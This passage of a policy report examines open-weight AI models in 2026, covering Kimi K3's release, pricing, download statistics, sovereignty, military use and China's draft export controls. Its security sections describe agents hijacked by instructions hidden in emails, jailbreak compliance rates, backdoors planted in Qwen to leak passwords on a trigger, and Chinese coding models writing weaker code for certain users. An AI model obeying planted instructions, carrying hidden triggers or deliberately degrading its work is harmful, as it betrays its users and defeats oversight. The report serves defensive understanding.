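For now, investors pay for much of this. Forkast reports that Moonshot raised $3.9 billion between late 2025 and May 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion. A company with that much money can give away models for years, but its investors will eventually expect income.

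### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, just before China's main AI conference, and called it the largest open-weight model in the world. Moonshot's launch post compares K3 with five other models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, K3 came first on about seven of the 35 tests and second or third on most of the others. Moonshot admitted that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference.

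Outside tests gave mostly similar results. Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its index, against 60 for Fable 5, 59 for Sol and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. Developers on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 was less reliable on facts. On another Artificial Analysis test, it answered 46 per cent of questions correctly, up from 33 per cent for K2.6, but its rate of made-up answers also rose, from 39 to 51 per cent.

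| Model | Price per million tokens of fresh input | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.95 | $4 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |

Models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work, so these prices alone don't show what a task costs. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, about 10 per cent less than Sol at $1.04, even though K3's token prices are about half of Sol's. Opus 4.8 cost $1.80. Two other Chinese open-weight models were far cheaper than K3, with GLM-5.2 at $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04.

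Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days. On 17 July the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell by 1.4 per cent. Ji and Pedone explain in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that K3 was only one cause, because investors were already worried about companies' spending on AI.

Moonshot's Chinese competitors did much worse that day. By midday in Hong Kong, shares in Z.ai's parent company had fallen 21.9 per cent and MiniMax's 13.8 per cent, according to Entrepreneur's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 Raises Stakes in China’s Open-Weight AI Race*. Both companies publish their models, so they compete with Moonshot for many of the same customers. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights and promised to publish it.

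These share prices fell before anyone outside Moonshot could download K3. Investors were therefore reacting to a strong new competitor and a promise to publish the weights, and their reaction can't show how publication itself affected anyone's income.

### Why K3's price didn't fall

On 27 July, the day the weights came out, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. If they had been competing freely, some would probably have charged less.

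K3's licence is a likely reason. It lets anyone use the model internally for free, but a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Almost every significant host passes that threshold. Interconnected expects Moonshot to receive a share of the hosts' revenue, though the terms aren't public. A commenter on Hugging Face blamed the uniform prices on the need for Moonshot's permission.

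The hosts may also have had little room to cut prices. Max Weinbach, an analyst whom Ji and Pedone interviewed, said running K3 well takes a $4 million to $6 million rack of Nvidia's newer chips. The hosts' first-day prices can't show which explanation matters more. A better test would be whether prices fall as hosts get better at running K3.

Licence fees can replace only part of the income from closed sales. In the invented example, other hosts sell 90 trillion tokens after publication. If the hosts' sales stayed the same, a fee of $1 per million tokens would bring the developer $90 million, less than a third of its loss. A larger fee would raise the price and drive customers away.

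The agreements also give Moonshot a new political problem. Interconnected argues that the US government could block a contract with a Chinese company more easily than it could stop an American host from downloading a file.

### Which companies have become less open?

Moonshot has tightened its terms. Under the licence for K2, its 2025 model, only the largest commercial users had to display the model's name, and hosts did not have to make a deal. According to BestHub, a technology site, MiniMax also restricted commercial use after Chinese cloud companies started selling cheap access to open-weight models. Alibaba has at times offered its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, although it still publishes many others.

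In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and in April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. By then Llama had lost much of its audience. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's most popular open models fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. Meta still released new open models in summer 2026.

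OpenAI became slightly more open when it released gpt-oss. Nvidia shows no sign of becoming less open, which makes sense because cheap models help it sell chips. Companies that need to earn money from the models themselves have the most reason to tighten their terms. Meta is harder to explain this way, unless it now hopes to sell access to its best models or thinks they are too valuable to share with competitors.

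### How many people use open-weight models?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who use open-weight models. The available figures count downloads, which are requests for files, or tokens, which measure how much text hosts process.

Lambert and Brand, who campaign for more American open models, tracked about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face. From November 2023 to March 2026, people and programs downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. Chinese models overtook American ones in summer 2025.

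Other counts give China very different shares. A Stanford analysis covered all kinds of models, not just language models, according to The Decoder. Another study, reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, counted only popular new models.

| What the figure covers | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
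| Downloads of popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Downloads of 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

China leads in every row, but a newspaper could cite either 17 per cent or 56 per cent, depending on the story it wanted to tell.

Press reports also compare download counts that measure different things. In August 2026 The Straits Times reported that Qwen had reached more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade body CCPIT, explains that the 3 billion is a cumulative total across all platforms. The Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026. Qwen's comparable figure is about 2.05 billion, still nearly five times Google's.

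Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from Moonshot, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

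Token counts are a better measure than downloads of how much work a model does. MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, had very few downloads after its release in December 2025. By January it was processing 27 per cent of the tokens sent to OpenRouter's most popular open models.

OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who like to compare models and prices, and its figures leave out purchases made directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings*, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from 3 to 9 August 2026 and American models 9.17 trillion. That would give Chinese models 79 per cent of the two countries' total. The newspaper, which is owned by the Chinese Communist Party, may have counted only the ten most-used models, since the top two account for more than half of its total for Chinese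 models. The Manhattan Institute puts the Chinese share of all OpenRouter tokens in April at just over 45 per cent.

Chinese models have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens because they are cheaper. Global Times cites an estimate by the bank UBS that they typically cost 10 to 20 per cent as much as foreign ones. If that held for every token in the August figures, Chinese models would have processed 79 per cent of the two countries' tokens but earned only 27 to 43 per cent of the revenue. Their share of revenue across the whole market is probably lower still, since direct sales of closed models don't pass through OpenRouter.

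### Do open weights prevent concentration?

Supporters argue that open weights stop a few companies from controlling AI. Florian Brand told Ji and Pedone that without open models, closed developers would decide who gets access to the technology.

The argument is most convincing for customers who already use a published model, because they aren't tied to one host. The leading developer can also lose its position quickly. Mistral, Meta and Alibaba each led in downloads or new adaptations at some point between late 2023 and early 2026, and a competitor doesn't need their permission to replace them.

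At any one time, though, use is concentrated in a few models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular of its more than 2 million public models accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Lambert and Brand found that 69 per cent of new adaptations in February 2026 were based on a Qwen model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that when people build on weights without the data and code, the original developer's choices become their defaults. Alibaba's decisions about how to train Qwen therefore affect tens of thousands of other models.

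Hosting is likely to be more concentrated for large models than for small ones. Few companies can afford the hardware to run Moonshot's K3, and its licence gives Moonshot some control over most of those that would sell access. Publishing a very large model may therefore move customers from one closed developer to a few cloud companies. Customers still benefit from that change as long as the cloud companies compete.

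Open weights do least to reduce concentration in the chip market. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* notes that Nvidia still dominates the hardware that open models run on. Every new host needs chips, so a successful open-weight model can reduce the power of the companies that sell models while increasing Nvidia's. Nvidia therefore has a commercial interest in open models, even when it presents itself as a defender of competition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July 2026 letter that urged American lawmakers not to restrict open models.

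### Do open weights undercut the income that pays for frontier models?

Closed developers can argue that if anyone can soon get a similar model cheaply, nobody will be able to recover the cost of training the next one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned after K3's launch that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

A closed developer's losses depend heavily on how soon an equivalent open-weight model arrives. In the invented example, the closed developer earns $40 million a month after running costs, so it needs seven and a half months to recover its $300 million. If the capability lag were four months, it would have recovered only $160 million when the open-weight model came out. It would then have to cut its price, persuade customers to stay for other reasons or release a better model.

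Closed developers can compete with open-weight models in several ways. Anthropic was charging $50 per million tokens of Fable 5's output when K3, three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index, cost $15. That price makes sense only if some customers will pay more for a small advantage in quality, or for reliability and support that the index doesn't measure. Closed developers can also reduce their costs. Tunguz, an investor, reports that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models, and calculates that the typical leading open-weight model in July 2026 was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2.

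Open weights still put pressure on prices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition, though he opposes one and says protection was never his goal, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Moonshot's new licence is stronger evidence, because Moonshot benefits from openness. The company evidently concluded that it couldn't let large hosts sell a model as expensive as K3 without paying for it.

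The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Ball's. Publishing a model's weights without restrictions makes it hard for the developer to recover the model's cost, and it shortens the time in which competitors can charge high prices for their own models. There is no public evidence that such publication has stopped any closed developer from funding a new frontier model. Testing this would require each model's monthly revenue before and after an open-weight model of similar quality appeared, and companies keep those figures private.

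## What does a country gain from weights it can run itself?

A government can benefit from a published model without getting ahead of other countries. A health ministry that uses one to search its records faster is better off even if every other health ministry can do the same. Publishing the weights doesn't by itself favour any country, because every government, including hostile ones, can download the same files. A country gets ahead only if it uses the model better than others do, or if other countries come to depend on models its own companies make.

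### Running a model at home

A government that uses a closed model has to send its data to whoever hosts the model. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, tax records and police files can stay there. South Korea temporarily removed DeepSeek's chatbot from local app stores over allegations that the company had sent users' data to China without consent, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*. That objection applies to the app, which sends each request to DeepSeek's servers. A South Korean ministry could run DeepSeek's weights on its own server without sending the company anything.

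Renting a server inside the country does not fully protect data from foreign governments. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes that the US CLOUD Act can force companies under American law to disclose data wherever they store it. If a German agency ran Alibaba's Qwen in an American company's Frankfurt data centre, Alibaba would not have the agency's data, but an American court might still be able to obtain it.

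A government that holds the weights also doesn't have to worry about losing the service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy off from email and other services because of EU sanctions, and restored them after the company sued. A foreign AI company could do the same to a ministry, by its own choice or on its government's orders. But a government can keep running an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it, as Shivam notes. The model also stays the same until the government decides to change it, so an agency that has tested it on hundreds of its own cases doesn't have to repeat the work when the supplier releases an update.

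Third, a government can adapt the model by fine-tuning it on the country's laws and on languages that foreign developers neglect, without asking the developer to make this a priority.

Canada's 2026 national AI strategy describes open-source AI as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Canada is also investing in domestic computing power. But a government that stops relying on a foreign model company usually still relies on a foreign chip maker, most often Nvidia. That dependence is less urgent, because chips already installed will normally keep working even if the chip maker refuses the next order.

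### Singapore, Bulgaria and Abu Dhabi

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Burmese. It trained the first versions from scratch in 2023 and has since built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, from November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen-based version has about 32 billion weights, so a school or small agency could run it on one good computer.

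INSAIT, a state-supported research institute in Bulgaria, built BgGPT by training foreign models further on Bulgarian text. It started with a Mistral model in early 2024 and moved to Gemma later that year. Bulgaria has fewer than 7 million people, so a foreign developer has little commercial reason to perfect its model's Bulgarian.

Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university, MBZUAI, used Qwen as the basis for K2 Think, a reasoning model it released in September 2025 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). For the next version, in early 2026, it used a base model it had trained itself. A country that can afford to train its own model can therefore use foreign weights as a temporary step.

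All three institutions got a usable model for much less than training one of similar quality from scratch would have cost. Evidence that any of the models has improved a public service is harder to find. Scores on language tests are a poor substitute for that evidence, because a model can write excellent Bulgarian and still give a taxpayer the wrong answer.

### What open weights offer a military

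*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an August 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that restricting open models might hurt the US Department of Defense. It said such models could give the department more suppliers, let it run AI securely on its own systems and help it with specialised tasks that commercial developers ignore.

CSIS compares model weights to the technical data for military equipment. Armed forces keep equipment for decades and want several companies to compete to service it, so those companies need access to the data. When the US Army chose a new assault aircraft, in a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder hadn't fully met its requirements for an open design. Similarly, if an intelligence tool is built on an open-weight model, the department can hire another contractor to retune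 it, which isn't possible with a closed model unless the developer helps.

The comparison is good but incomplete, because a contractor with the weights but no training data can adapt a model but can't always trace a fault to its source. CSIS also calls its evidence preliminary. It asks the department to record where it uses open models and what they save, which suggests that nobody had those figures in 2024.

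A military needs a copy of a model that it controls, and it could try to buy one from a closed developer even if the weights aren't public. CSIS thinks such developers are unlikely to let competing contractors modify their weights. They may also restrict how the model is used. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. If a military runs an open-weight model, no supplier is in a position to refuse such uses, and whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts that military.

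### From Llama to DeepSeek

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights for military use. They trained the model, which they called ChatBIT, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence work. The researchers reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this. Their paper shows interest in Llama but doesn't establish that any Chinese unit used ChatBIT.

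Llama's terms prohibited military use, and Meta called the Chinese work unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The old rule had probably restrained the American armed forces more than the Chinese ones, because the Americans were more likely to obey it. Meta later extended the permission to several allied governments and, in September 2025, to NATO and EU institutions.

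Since then, the two countries' positions have almost reversed. Chinese military researchers have much less need for Llama because Chinese companies now publish stronger models. In 2025, Reuters found DeepSeek mentioned in Chinese military procurement notices. Meta has kept the weights of some newer models private. American officials now worry more about Americans using Chinese weights. The US Department of Energy has started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) recommends that federal agencies that benefit from running their own models prefer secure American open-weight ones.

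### Do Chinese models carry Beijing's views?

A government that runs somebody else's weights also gets whatever the developer trained into them. In September 2025, CAISI tested whether DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that one of them, V3.1, did so in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the bias came from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

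In December 2025, CAISI reported a bigger difference between languages in a later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This test used a larger set of questions, so its figures can't be compared with those for V3.1. On this evidence, Singapore, where many people speak Mandarin, has more reason to worry about political bias than most Spanish-speaking countries.

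Developers may be able to remove much of this bias. CTGT, an American company that makes custom models, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT benefits from this result because it sells distilled models to cautious customers, although it says those models don't use Chinese models. The result is also about the new, distilled model, so a government that runs DeepSeek's own weights still gets DeepSeek's answers.

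### Weaker safeguards and insecure code

A model may help its user with something harmful, or an outsider may hijack it. In a hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows those instructions instead of its user's. A government can reduce harmful use by controlling who uses the model and adding its own filters. Hijacking is more worrying for the government because the government itself would be the victim.

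In 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models were poor at refusing malicious requests and resisting hijacking. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models, the Manhattan Institute reports. Agents built on DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those built on American models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same tests, so openness was not the cause.

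By July 2026, one Chinese developer, Z.ai, had improved considerably. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on its GLM-5.2 model, and none succeeded. The model also resisted longer than other open-weight models when a program searched for new attacks, though not as long as closed American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build a working attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

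In this comparison, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from the bare weights, while the closed American models had their developers' external filters switched on. That was somewhat unfair to GLM-5.2 as a model, but it fairly compared what customers receive, since a government that downloads GLM-5.2 has to supply its own filters.

Other tests have found similar gaps. A joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

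CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary has called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, because CAISI found a widening gap in ability between American and Chinese models while an independent index showed a steady one. CAISI's security findings are easier to trust, because its results for GLM-5.2 on hijacking were favourable and Britain had a role in testing K3.

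In 2025 CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even when the subject had nothing to do with the task. The share of answers with such flaws rose from about 19 per cent to about 27 per cent. According to the Manhattan Institute, the American contractor Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The vulnerability score of one of them, Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130 per cent.

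These results don't prove sabotage. CrowdStrike thought they were more likely a side effect of political training, because a model that learns to treat some subjects as bad may behave worse in general when they come up. Whatever the cause, flawed code is a problem for a ministry that installs it, so the ministry should have someone check the code for flaws, as with code from any model.

### Why can't testing prove a model clean?

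A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put one into a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When run in a programming tool, the altered model disclosed a project's passwords in response to the trigger, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

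An attacker may not need the weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and one more useful to an attacker might take more documents.

These were all demonstrations by researchers. Neither the Manhattan Institute, which campaigns for American alternatives to Chinese models, nor Semafor found solid evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a published Chinese model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be very hard to find.

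Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens and the model knows 100,000 different tokens. The number of possible triggers is

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

A tester who could try a billion of them every second would need more than 300 million years.

Testing with ordinary requests is quicker but tells the tester less. If 1 request in 10,000 caused bad behaviour, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 random requests would be

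(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A tester who sees no bad behaviour in 30,000 requests can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only for requests like those in the test. An attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. Inspecting the weights directly is not yet a reliable alternative.

### What a user can check

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Their main advice is to establish where a file came from before testing how the model behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

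| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the publisher's digital signature | Nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Scan the files for malicious code | Whether they contain known kinds of malware | New malware, and anything hidden in the weights |
| Test the model, and test it again after any change | How it handles the cases in the test | How it reacts to an unknown trigger |
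| Restrict and monitor what the model can reach | How much damage it could do | Whether it has a backdoor |

If Alibaba had signed the original, the first check would catch a copy like ProjectDiscovery's being passed off as Alibaba's. The guidance advises users to record a missing signature as an unresolved risk. Scanning matters because some models come in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code when someone loads the file. Users should repeat their tests after fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model, because these changes can weaken its safeguards without affecting its ordinary performance.

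The last check may be the most useful to a government that suspects the publisher. A model that summarises documents on an isolated machine can't send them abroad, no matter what its trigger is. But isolation does little to protect against insecure code written by the model, because staff will copy the code out and install it themselves.

Microsoft and Nvidia both profit when organisations feel safe running open models, so they have an interest in presenting the risks as manageable. Even so, they state openly in the guidance how much work it leaves to the user. In December, Nvidia added a free set of tests and training tools called Model Risk Bench. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, a public index now uses the same list of risks and tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so developers can see whether stronger safeguards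 make a model less useful.

Buying only from friendly countries is difficult because a model released in one country may be built on weights from another. *Models Don't Have Passports*, published by the American networking company Cisco, notes that some of Nvidia's Nemotron models derive from Qwen, a Chinese model family. A ministry that banned Chinese models would have to decide whether the ban covered these American ones.

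Users also depend on developers to tell them about problems. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go to Chinese state databases. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Beijing regulates how companies disclose such flaws. A foreign government running the affected software might therefore learn of them late.

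### What influence does the publishing country gain?

A country whose companies publish popular models gains some prestige. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that after Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, some Chinese commentators contrasted dangerous American AI with a helpful Chinese model, though others worried about what such models could do. The Chinese and American governments both see open weights as a diplomatic tool. According to siliconsandstudio's *The Model You Downloaded*, in summer 2026 China launched a new international institution and made open weights central to what it offered other countries, while the United States began asking allies to choose a side.

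Developers in the publishing country also set a model's defaults, such as which languages it handles best and how it answers questions about history, and many users will never change them. American officials fear that heavy use of Chinese models could gradually shift public opinion towards Beijing's views. The tests of DeepSeek and Kimi are evidence that the models give biased answers, but nobody appears to have measured whether those answers change what people believe or what their governments do.

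Hedlin argues that the United States could use its own open-weight models to spread better safeguards around the world. He also thinks Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both countries had leading open-weight models, since each would be giving up something similar. The first argument is weaker because users can strip out the safeguards that exist today, so it depends on American researchers inventing ones that last.

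Published weights give a country much less power to coerce others than a hosted service does. A government can order a company to cut off a foreign customer's access to a hosted model, but it can't disable weights the customer has already downloaded. Its leverage comes mostly from withholding future versions, and that leverage is limited while several countries publish good models. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Singapore's existing Qwen-based model would still run, and AI Singapore could build the next one on another company's weights, as it has done before.

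## How do states keep weights as a national asset?

A state that wants a model to give it an advantage over other countries has to stop the developer from publishing the weights. It can't limit a release to its own citizens, because any one of them could pass the files to someone abroad. Meta released LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, and the files leaked within little more than a week.

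Restricting the weights also prevents the country's own hospitals, universities and small companies from running and adapting the model as they like, and its developers lose the foreign users that publication would bring. The advantage may be brief too, since competitors often match a closed model within months.

A government can require a licence to export weights, order a company to restrict access to a model, or compel the company to serve the state, and perhaps take the company over. These powers can affect models that a company hasn't released or still hosts, but they do very little about copies that people in other countries already have.

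### China's draft of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban the export of six of the AI technologies, including some that generate malicious code, and require a licence for the other 17. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

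- the developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters, or weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The first test currently catches nothing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Kimi K3 helps explain why. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights at a time, so to reach the threshold Moonshot would have needed about

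10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as the Apertus team used. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion weights for every token, 6 trillion tokens would have been enough.

K3 does meet the second test, as do ERNIE 5.0 and two large Qwen models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi had no models large enough, but ChinaTalk expects their next ones to be. A developer could avoid this test by staying just under two trillion weights, though it might still meet the third.

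The ranking test is the broadest and vaguest. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, the efficiency of its training or how often people use it, and the draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking. A cheap, popular model might need a licence because of its usage alone. A model might also need a licence one month and not the next.

For a model that meets any of the tests, the controls cover the finished weights, source code, the model's design, important copies saved during training, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training code private anyway. China could therefore let a model's weights go abroad while keeping much of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

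### What counts as "important data"?

The draft would also require an export licence for a model that a company trains on "important data" and offers as a service. China's internet regulator broadly defines such data as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Exporting a model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be illegal.

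Accounts differ on how the data rule combines with the other tests. The Straits Times says a model must meet both the important-data and large-size conditions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), both by law firms, treat the data as a separate ground for control. The law firms are probably right. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing firm, notes that a model excused under the data rule can still need a licence under the others, which would make little sense if all the conditions had to apply at once.

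The draft excuses a model if anyone can lawfully obtain the important data from public sources. It also excuses one if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, but only if:

- the data didn't substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned
- the developer took the necessary security measures
- the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers.

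If officials measured the share in tokens, 0.1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set would be 15 billion tokens. That is a lot of sensitive text, so the other conditions may matter more than the percentage.

### Which exports would need permission?

The Commerce Ministry answered questions about the draft the day it came out, and IT之家 reprinted the answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

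| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreigners through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may get an automatic licence |
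| Installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Licence required |

The draft rules don't cover technology that is already public, so they would give Beijing no means of stopping a company in India that downloaded K3 in July from continuing to use it. The developer of a new model would have to file with the ministry before publishing the weights, but the controls would no longer apply to the weights once they were published.

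The ministry promised that exports with automatic licences could go ahead upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Colville also thought the extra paperwork could delay or prevent agreements between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. Those agreements matter more now that some developers require large hosts to sign one, as Moonshot does for K3.

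If the ministry approves every publication, the draft will restrict open-weight models very little. But the government would still get notice of each important release and a procedure it could later tighten, perhaps by requiring an ordinary licence for models that are good at hacking. Thorbecke reaches much the same conclusion in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so.

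The ministry also promised to ease exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. China could therefore use export licences to reward friendly governments, but not for models whose weights anyone can download.

### Has China adopted the draft?

The public could comment until 15 November. China does not appear to have announced a final version since then, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as proposed.

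One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register exports of all 40 technologies in advance. They must also register exports that were already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, a category that may be meant to include publication.

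The rule on foreign control closes another way for weights to leave the country, the sale of the company that holds them. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese officials later forced the companies to undo the deal. ChinaTalk argues that under the new rules a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the company moved abroad first. A buyer who gets the whole company also gets the weights, the training code and many of the people who understand them, so controlling such sales may be more useful than controlling published files.

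### What did Chinese developers do next?

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a Chinese state broadcaster's social media account. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relayed the claim on 23 October. State media have a reason to make the procedure look easy, but the report is some evidence that registration wasn't blocking publication.

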